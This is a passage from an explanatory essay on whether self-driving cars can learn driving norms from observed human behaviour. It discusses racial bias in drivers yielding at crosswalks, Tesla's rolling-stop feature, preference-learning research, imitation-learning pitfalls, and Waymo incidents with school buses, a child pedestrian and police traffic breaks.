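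*Racial Bias in Drivers' Yielding Behavior at Crosswalks* (Kahn, McMahon and colleagues, 2017), a larger follow-up, had less consistent results. Men and women in identical grey T-shirts waited at the kerb of another Portland street, before and after the city marked a crossing there. Before the change, the first car stopped in 9 of 319 trials, which is too few to show much about race. Afterwards, a car eventually stopped in 97 per cent of trials. The city had also painted a line about ten feet before the crossing to show drivers where to stop.

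| Pedestrian at the marked crossing | First car stopped | Average wait | Car stopped behind the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 56% | 7.8 s | 52% |
| White women | 62% | 8.8 s | 55% |
| Black men | 46% | 8.6 s | 29% |
| Black woman | 51% | 8.3 s | 33% |

The longer wait for Black pedestrians did not reappear. The first car stopped somewhat less often for them, but this difference was only borderline statistically significant. The clearest difference was in where cars stopped. Most drivers who gave way to a Black pedestrian stopped past the line. Each group had at most three pedestrians, and only one Black woman took part in this phase, so some of the differences may reflect the individual pedestrians.

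*Examining racial bias as a potential factor in pedestrian crashes* (Coughenour, Clark and colleagues, 2017) measured how drivers responded to one Black and one White woman at two crossings in Las Vegas. According to Insurance Journal's *Black Pedestrians at Higher Risk Than Whites at Crosswalks from Motorists Not* (2017), drivers in the high-income area gave way slightly more often to the Black woman while she was at the kerb, 55 per cent of the time against 47. But once she was in the road, at least one car drove through in 20.6 per cent of her crossings, compared with 2.9 per cent of the White woman's, or about seven crossings against one, as each woman made roughly 30. The low-income area showed no significant difference. A later Las Vegas study, *Exploring Race, Gender, and Class Bias as a Factor in Pedestrian Crashes*, added a Black and a White man and found that drivers gave way less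 often to men and to Black pedestrians.

These studies are fairly good evidence that some drivers treat Black pedestrians worse, but weak evidence of how much worse or in what way. They also cannot identify the cause, as the Portland researchers acknowledged in a statement quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *Racial Bias Extends to the Crosswalk*. Coughenour told UNLV, her university, that any bias is probably unconscious, because drivers decide so quickly.

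An IRL system can fit behaviour without identifying its cause. If the pedestrian's race were a feature, fitting the system to the Portland data would produce a weight of about 1.0 against stopping behind the line for a Black pedestrian, in the same log-odds units as before. That weight would make the system's predictions more accurate, but most drivers would not endorse it. If the bias is unconscious, many would be dismayed to learn they had it.

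An engineer could delete race from the data. Leaving out a real influence would help here, although leaving out road width misled the learner in the dispute about bicycle lanes. The car would then stop behind the line at the overall rate of 44 per cent for everyone, which is still poor driving. However, a network that works from camera images can respond to skin colour even if nobody lists it as a feature. The engineer also has to know which influences to remove. Drivers may also stop more readily for a small child, and the engineer can't tell from the recordings which differences reflect care and which reflect prejudice.

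### Rolling through stop signs

Engineers can also deliberately build common but unlawful behaviour into a car. In October 2020, Tesla gave some users of its driver-assistance software a feature called "rolling stop". According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the feature let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. It worked only if the driver had turned it on, every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car had a good view and detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. After meeting the US road safety regulator twice in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars to disable the feature. It knew of no crashes caused by the feature.

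Tesla wrote in its recall report that the feature was "designed to allow" rolling stops, and listed the conditions its engineers had set. The report therefore doesn't support the claim, sometimes made, that this is an example of a machine picking up bad habits from people.

A later Tesla system learned from recordings of human drivers. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) describes a demonstration in which the car slowed at a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5 per cent of drivers in Tesla's data came to a full stop. Musk said Tesla had trained the system separately to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. If Elluswamy's figure is right, a system that imitated the average driver would roll through stop signs without anyone designing it to.

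Rolling stops differ from the bias at crossings because many drivers would probably defend a slow roll through an empty intersection with a clear view. If so, the behaviour is common and approved of, but still illegal. A machine that learned injunctive norms perfectly would then break the law, unless it had also learned that people want cars to obey laws they don't always obey themselves.

### Whose behaviour counts

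A learner needs a group of people to learn from, and groups differ. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, propose that an AI system should pick up the values of the community where it operates, much as a child does. They tested the idea with 190 White and 110 Latino participants in the United States, who played a cooking game. Each participant controlled a chef who earned points by delivering onion soup. A computer program controlled a second chef, though participants thought it was another person. The second chef had to walk further for onions and regularly asked for help. Participants could pass an onion across, but this took time that they could have spent on their own soup.

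In the first one-minute round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers trained a separate reward function on each group's play, using a version of maximum entropy IRL with a neural network. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other chef having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino model and 0.08 in the White one.

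They also used these numbers in a new task, where a simulated agent could keep its money or donate some to a poorer agent. The agent with values learned from the Latino group donated more often. A learned reward can therefore carry over to a task that looks quite different, although the researchers specified by hand that onions and money were both resources. They did not check whether Latino and White people differ in the same way in the donation task, so the agent may have generalised to something that neither group would do.

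The game also may not have measured culture. The White group was 78 per cent female and the Latino group 52 per cent, and Oliveira and colleagues mention that gender and political leaning may have influenced sharing. Variation within each group was about twice as large as the gap between their averages, so a group's average is a poor guide to any one member. The behaviour was also easy to change. Participants whose partner helped them in the second round shared significantly more in the third, while the others hardly changed. If drivers respond similarly, a fleet of cars that never let anyone merge could make nearby drivers less generous, and this would look like the local custom in later recordings.

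Local custom is a good guide where drivers mainly need to predict each other. If everyone in a city expects whoever reaches a narrow bridge first to cross first, a visitor who gets there first and waits will cause confusion. Custom is a worse guide to how much danger drivers may impose on others. Recordings of drivers passing cyclists capture the drivers' choices but leave out the cyclists' views. As Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge, a system that learns from a community can also learn its prejudices. They suggest filtering out discriminatory or unlawful behaviour, but the standard for what to filter out has to come from somewhere other than the behaviour.

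Another option is to learn from careful drivers. Greenspun (2023) quotes a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk in which Shroff, a Tesla engineer, says the company used only recordings in which people had handled a situation well. Human labellers graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver" would do.

This is better than averaging over everyone, and it could remove some of the bias at crossings. If the labellers rejected every video of a car driving past a waiting pedestrian, the system would learn only from drivers who stopped. The labellers might still miss that drivers stopped closer to some pedestrians than to others, because each video could look acceptable by itself. The system would also learn the labellers' standard rather than the drivers', because the labellers decide which examples count as good. Uber's star ratings come from passengers,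 who may rate a driver highly for getting them to the airport on time, even if cyclists on the way objected to the driving.

### Learning from disapproval

On Hart's account, a machine that learns norms from behaviour should use criticism as evidence. Drivers honk, cyclists shout, residents complain and the police issue fines. These reactions can distinguish a norm, such as stopping at a red light, from behaviour that is merely common, such as steering around a pothole.

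Horns are a poor signal of disapproval because impatient drivers use them too. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of every 1,000 drivers who wait behind a cyclist are honked at by the car behind, and 5 out of every 1,000 who pass too close are honked at by somebody else. A learner that treated each horn as disapproval would conclude that waiting is ten times as bad as passing too close. The cyclist has the most reason to object, but a bicycle is unlikely to have a horn that a passing car's microphone would pick up.

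Fines reflect the law more closely, but they depend on where the police and cameras are. Complaints are more informative because they take more effort and come with an explanation. When NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, looked into alleged incidents of Teslas entering opposing lanes or making similar errors while driving themselves, it had 18 complaints but only two crash reports and two media reports.

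People also judge machines by a different standard. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the regulator opened a review in October 2026 after someone filed a petition, with links to three videos, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis were speeding in active school zones. No crashes were reported. Human drivers speed in school zones every school day, but hardly anyone petitions a federal agency about it. A car that inferred from the lack of petitions that speeding was acceptable would be wrong about what people accept from a car.

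Disapproval is least useful for identifying discrimination. A driver who doesn't stop for one Black pedestrian might not have stopped for anyone, so a witness has little to object to. The bias appears only when someone compares many crossings. A researcher would need almost 400 crossings by each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Portland in how often the first car stopped.

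### Asking people what is right

The most direct way to find out what people approve of is to ask them. Oliveira and colleagues contrast their approach with the Moral Machine experiment, which collected explicit judgements about the ethics of self-driving cars. A survey can cover situations that almost never happen and can include pedestrians and cyclists. Few people would say that a driver should stop closer to a Black pedestrian, so a learner trained on stated judgements would be much less likely to pick up that bias.

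The best argument for relying on behaviour rather than what people say is that people can claim priorities they don't act on. Nearly all the drivers in the Jordanian survey said they always responded properly to ambulances, but almost half fell short of the researchers' standard. A driver can say that cyclists' safety comes first without giving anything up. If she waits eight seconds behind a cyclist, she does give something up, and her behaviour shows how much she is willing to sacrifice. Her claim doesn't help in choosing a speed, because nobody would drive if safety came before everything else. Drivers also act on knowledge that they can't put into words.

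This argument is strong when the person who chooses also bears the consequences. If someone takes a longer, quieter route to work, she gives up her own time, and her choice is better evidence of what she wants than any questionnaire. The argument is much weaker when the consequences fall on someone else. A driver who doesn't stop at a crossing saves herself a few seconds, but the pedestrian, who had no say, is delayed and put in danger. Her choice shows how much of his safety she is willing to trade for her time, but not that the trade is fair.

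### Combining demonstrations with preferences

*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations with stated preferences. Its method first uses IRL to learn a separate reward function from each demonstrator. A person then compares pairs of possible behaviours and says which is better. The method uses these answers to work out how much weight each reward function should get, with the same exponential model of choice as the methods described earlier. It selects the pairs whose answers should rule out the most possible weightings.

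In one simulation, MORAL trained an agent to fight a fire and rescue six people in a small grid. The agent learned about rescuing from 50 demonstrations and about the trade-off between the two tasks from 25 questions. On average, it saved 5.76 people and spent 40 of its 75 time steps fighting the fire. A standard method that learned only from comparisons saved nearly as many people but spent just 12 steps on the fire, even after 1,000 questions. MORAL had an advantage in this test because it also received demonstrations and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire, but 25 questions is still few enough to be practical.

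A second experiment used two demonstrators with different priorities, one who helped people and one who cleaned floors, but both avoided breaking vases. The researchers then answered the questions as though they wanted more vases broken, but the agent broke fewer and fewer as training went on. Every reward function available to it came from someone who avoided breaking vases, so no combination of them would favour breaking one. Peschl and colleagues say this protects against people who give malicious answers, provided that all the demonstrators behaved safely.

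The same property would make a shared prejudice hard to correct. Suppose a car learned separate reward functions from hurried and patient drivers, and both groups stopped closer to Black pedestrians. Even if people answered every question in favour of equal treatment, the method would have only biased reward functions to combine. The Portland data suggest that different groups of drivers could share a bias like this. Kahn and colleagues found no sign that drivers' race or gender affected which pedestrians they stopped for, although the study recorded few drivers who weren't White.

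All of MORAL's demonstrations and answers came from computer programs. Its errors rose sharply when a tenth of the answers were random. One person also sets the final trade-off. Peschl and colleagues, who ran these tests, accept that technical methods alone cannot settle which values a system should have.

### Agreed norms in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for most AI systems. It proposes that a system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, which everyone with a stake in that role should negotiate and agree on. A self-driving car would then aim to be a good driver, rather than to satisfy its passenger or match what most drivers want.

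One reason they give is that people's preferences change and adapt to whatever is available. Someone who has cycled for years on dangerous roads may come to regard a gap of 80 centimetres as generous. Another is that a preference may be unacceptable, and adding up millions of preferences does not exclude the unacceptable ones. Finally, people who compare two outputs of an AI system are often judging how good each one is of its kind, not saying what they want overall. For example, a passenger who is late might prefer a ride in which the car squeezed past a cyclist, but would probably say the car drove better on a ride in which it waited. A learner that treats both answers as preferences fails to separate what she wants from what she thinks is good driving.

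Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider learned rewards reasonable for narrow tasks in which people readily trade one value for another, such as planning a journey. Driving includes many decisions of this kind, such as how gently to brake or when to change lanes on an empty motorway. Deciding how close to pass a cyclist is different, because the cyclist has a claim that doesn't depend on how much the driver values her own time.

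Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already defines a standard by role. It requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. But people who agree that a car should drive carefully may still disagree about how long it should wait behind a cyclist, and a residents' meeting would struggle to settle on a number. Agreed standards, like other rules, have what Hart called open texture, meaning that their general wording leaves some cases unsettled. Observing drivers can help in these cases by showing what careful people do when the standard doesn't give a figure.

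An agreement can also go out of date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes this criticism of language models trained on people's preferences, because the data record those preferences at one time, while users and the world keep changing. A standard that stakeholders negotiated once and never revisited would have the same fault.

The advantage of an agreed norm is clearest in cases like equal treatment at crossings. People can adopt this norm without knowing how drivers behave now, and can test whether a car follows it without inspecting its software. NITC, the transport research institute that funded the Portland studies, reports that Seattle's transport department has been comparing how often drivers stop for White pedestrians and for pedestrians of colour. The city could run the same comparison on a fleet of automated cars.

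## How have automated cars behaved in these situations?

Automated cars now drive enough in ordinary traffic for regulators to check them against standards like these. Most of the public record concerns Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that it operates in 15 US cities. Its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but they have also driven past stopped school buses and tried to get around the police.

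A failure like this is evidence about learning from human drivers only if someone traces it to something the car learned from them. A misread camera image, a badly written rule or a wrong answer from a remote worker could cause the same behaviour.

### From copying drivers to grading the car

Waymo's early research relied largely on imitating human drivers. For *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a network on about 30 million examples from about 60 days of human driving. A separate system identified the lanes, vehicles and traffic lights, so the network only had to learn where to go. Imitation alone failed in complex situations, so the researchers simulated mistakes that the human drivers hadn't made, shifting the recorded car by up to half a metre and training the network to steer back. They also penalised collisions and leaving the road. With these additions, the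 network could drive a real car.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much practice with penalties helps an automated car. One system only copied human drivers, using more than 100,000 miles of city driving. Another also practised in simulation, where it lost reward for collisions and for leaving the road. The system that only copied did well in easy scenes, which the recordings covered thoroughly. In the hardest scenes, the system that also practised failed over 38 per cent less often than the one that only copied. The researchers wrote the penalties themselves rather than inferring them from the drivers.

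Waymo has since moved much further from copying. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes replacing many small models with a few large ones and letting data, rather than "brittle human priors", determine what matters in a scene. The system practises in simulated traffic that reacts to its actions. Another AI system, the Critic, looks for bad driving in the millions of miles the cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated ones. It checks for safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking. On the road, a separate safety system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo has also built a virtual human driver called ReD to help its cars avoid accidents. According to *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026), the company likened ReD to a behavioural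 crash dummy.

The safety system works much like the hand-written rules in HAVA, which overrode learned habits. The priorities of Waymo's cars can therefore come from several sources. If a car waits behind a cyclist, it may have learned to do so from recordings, from practice or from the Critic's grades, and nobody could tell which by watching it.

Tesla relies more heavily on recordings of human driving. It trains a single network end to end to turn camera images into driving commands. Tesla's software chief, Elluswamy, defended this approach in a public post in October 2025, partly by arguing that human values are very hard to write as code and easier to learn from data. In his example, a car had to either drive through a large puddle or move into the oncoming lane. Moving over is usually a bad idea, but here the view was clear and nobody was coming.

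This is a good argument against a fixed ranking of rules, but it doesn't show that the network learned the right trade-off. A network that had only learned to avoid large dark patches on the road would also have moved over. Waymo rejects pure end-to-end driving because it is hard to understand how such a system makes decisions.

### Why rare situations are hard to learn

Drivers rarely encounter ambulances, stopped school buses or police roadblocks. Training usually reduces a learner's average error over all the recordings. If the error is the same everywhere, doubling it in a situation that makes up 0.03 per cent of the recordings raises the average by only 0.03 per cent, so training does little to correct the larger error.

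Small errors also matter more in driving than in labelling photographs, because a car has to continue from wherever its last error left it. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and gets one in a thousand wrong in situations like those in its recordings of human drivers. Over ten seconds, it would average 0.1 mistakes if no mistake affected later decisions. But good drivers rarely drift towards a cyclist, so the recordings may contain no example of what to do after the first mistake. If the car then got every remaining decision wrong, the average would be 4.9 mistakes. Ross and Bagnell proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that, in the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of decisions. ChauffeurNet's invented mistakes were meant to show the network how to recover.

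A learner can also predict a driver's actions very well by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts nearly all the braking, so the learner may ignore the pedestrian the driver was braking for. When the learner drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake and does worse than a learner that couldn't see the dashboard.

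A car's own last action can mislead it in the same way. Suppose a ten-minute recording contains ten stops, again with ten decisions a second. A learner that always repeats the last action is wrong only when a stop begins or ends, which is 20 decisions out of 6,000. It scores 99.7 per cent, but on the road it would never start to brake. To prevent this, ChauffeurNet hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples.

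A stopped school bus could cause the same confusion. Drivers who come up to one often find other cars already waiting, so a learner might stop for the queue rather than the bus, and drive past the bus when no other cars are there. The Melbourne data left out road width, whereas this recording includes the bus, but it offers little evidence that the bus, rather than the queue, made drivers stop. De Haan and colleagues trained their learner to act on many possible sets of causes. They then chose between the sets by letting it act and seeing the results, or by asking an expert what to do in a few well-chosen situations.

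### Rating more than one good answer

In 2025, Waymo released WOD-E2E, a dataset of rare scenes for training and testing end-to-end systems. Its 4,021 recordings, about 12 hours in total, show situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of daily driving. If that is a share of driving time, finding 12 hours of them takes at least 40,000 hours of recorded driving.

Researchers usually score a driving model by how far its planned path is from the one the human driver took. This works badly in rare scenes, where several very different paths may be acceptable. Suppose a cyclist wobbles and the recorded driver drops back. A model that planned to pass with two metres to spare on an empty road would score badly, but one that planned to creep up to the cyclist's back wheel might score well because its path is closer to the recorded one. For WOD-E2E, human raters instead scored alternative paths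 through the same scene, and a model does well if its path is close to one the raters liked.

Raters can give a low score to what the recorded driver did, which helps where common behaviour is bad. But their scores, like survey answers, may show what they approve of better than how long they would wait themselves. The scores also depend on the raters' own standards, as the grades from Tesla's labellers do.

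### Stopped school buses

Texas, like other states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus with its stop signals on while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week at the time, and the agency thought there had very likely been similar incidents.

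*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had a feature to keep them from delaying priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

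Both of the car's priorities were reasonable. A driver who is blocking a bus should move, unless the bus is picking up or dropping off children. Waymo's fix in effect reordered these priorities, so the car no longer put getting out of a bus's way above staying stopped while children get on or off.

Waymo attributes the failure to the combination of a feature its engineers designed and a new prediction method. The recall report does not specify whether that method was learned from recordings of people, so the failure is not evidence for or against learning from observation.

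The company knew of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. At two million miles a week, that is about one citation for every 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles involved no school bus, and the police don't cite every violation. Dividing violations by the number of stopped buses the cars encountered would give a more useful rate, and would also allow a fair comparison with human drivers. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally.

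Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The same article reports that Atlanta's schools recorded six violations, while Education Week (2026) reports nine there since May 2025. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when students usually travel, and Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply.

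Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and three other cars then went past. The Waymo car prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. After a fourth car had passed, the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

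The remote worker made the immediate error here, although the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The car had stopped correctly before contacting the worker. A system learning from a recording of that street would have had examples of five other vehicles passing the bus illegally.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the software fix. It has not yet determined what caused them. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). This is encouraging, although some violations don't lead to citations.

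### A child outside a school

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road in front of it, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo car was doing 17 mph in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph zone. She reported minor injuries.

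Waymo said its car braked to under 6 mph before hitting the child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The company used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy. If the model is right, the car reacted much better than a good driver would have.

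NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) concerns whether the car was cautious enough before it hit the child. It was drop-off time, and other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Much of driving carefully outside a school is choosing a safe speed before anything happens.

A rough calculation shows how much that speed mattered. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers. The car slowed from 17 mph to 6, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. The table applies the same braking, from the same point, to other starting speeds.

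| Speed before braking | Speed on reaching the girl |
|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit) | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph (the Waymo car) | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | 2 mph |
| 15 mph (the limit 12 metres back) | Stops before reaching her |

Driving two miles an hour slower could have let the car stop before hitting the girl, though the published speeds are rounded, and a slower car would have arrived later, when she might have been somewhere else. Waymo's comparison omits the effect of a slower approach if its model driver approaches at the same speed as the car. A careful person who had noticed the children and the double-parked cars might have been driving at 12 miles an hour.

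The car was travelling at 17 mph, within the speed limit, and investigators have not announced a cause for the collision. It may have been going that speed because people drive that way there, because an engineer chose a margin below the limit, or for some other reason. The collision therefore can't show how well the car had learned from human drivers.

### In the way of emergency crews

Robotaxis have also blocked emergency services. After such incidents, Texas introduced rules requiring operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). There appears to be no public finding about which part of the cars failed, so these incidents are not evidence about learning either.

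California has given emergency crews more direct control. Operators must answer their calls within 30 seconds, as KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports. Officials can also electronically instruct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Such an instruction should work well for a large fire, where the cars don't need to detect that they are in the way. It is too slow for an ambulance stuck behind a robotaxi at a red light, so the car still has to respond to the siren by itself.

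During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at intersections and blocked traffic. Waymo wrote afterwards that its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm as a precaution, and that a surge in these requests had created a backlog.

### The police traffic break

To clear debris from a freeway, California police sometimes slow all the traffic and hold it behind their patrol cars, a manoeuvre they call a traffic break. On 6 November 2026, a driverless Waymo car reached one on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars. An officer swerved into the gap to block it, and the car eventually settled back into the stopped traffic.

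Someone who had never seen a traffic break would probably have worked out from the patrol cars and the waiting drivers that nobody was supposed to pass. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, wonders whether the car recognises police only when their lights are flashing. If it learned this from recordings in which police at work nearly always had their lights on, that would be causal confusion. But the car may equally have recognised the police and misread what they were doing, or followed a general rule about overtaking slow vehicles. The Highway Patrol described only what happened, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles gave no technical cause when it cited the incident.

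The department was also responding to an incident the day before, when three Waymo cars drove into closed lanes on Highway 101. It barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways starting 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in other states too. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company must show its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they can return.

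This was the second pause of the year. Waymo had taken its cars off freeways in May because they could enter closed construction zones and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA's recall notice, the remedy would be software that detects and avoids these zones. The cars returned to freeways in late July and early August with what Waymo called "advanced scene recognition". By the end of November, the company had recalled 4,488 cars over 11 more entries into closed lanes and had no final fix (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*).

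The promised remedy suggests that detection was part of the problem, although a car can also detect the cones and misjudge which lane they close. With both school buses and construction zones, Waymo corrected the software for one kind of situation and more violations followed. Engineers may be unable to anticipate enough of the variations, or the later incidents may have had unrelated causes, such as the remote worker's wrong answer in Austin.

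### Cyclists and the crash record

Waymo has a much better crash record than human drivers. The company claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, according to Potter. An earlier study by Waymo researchers (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. It found 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer involving cyclists.

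Waymo produced these figures itself, but modest flaws in the benchmarks could not explain differences this large, and federal rules require the company to report crashes like the one in Santa Monica. However, the benchmarks include drunk and distracted drivers, so a car could easily beat them and still fall short of the "careful and competent" driver standard in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act.

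Crash rates also leave out much of what people expect from a considerate driver. The 12 school-bus citations would not affect Waymo's crash rate, because none of those cars hit anyone. A car that always passed cyclists with 60 centimetres to spare would frighten them every day but might seldom hit one.

In February 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco set off from a four-way stop and hit a cyclist, who reported only minor scratches. Waymo attributed the collision to a blocked view, saying that a truck had hidden the cyclist, who was following it and turned across the car's path. Its account identifies no fault in the car and leaves open how slowly a car should set off when a truck hides part of the intersection.

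Researchers could use bicycle sensors like the ones Beck and colleagues used in Melbourne to measure how much room automated cars give cyclists. They would not need the companies' data or permission, and they could compare automated and human drivers on the same streets.
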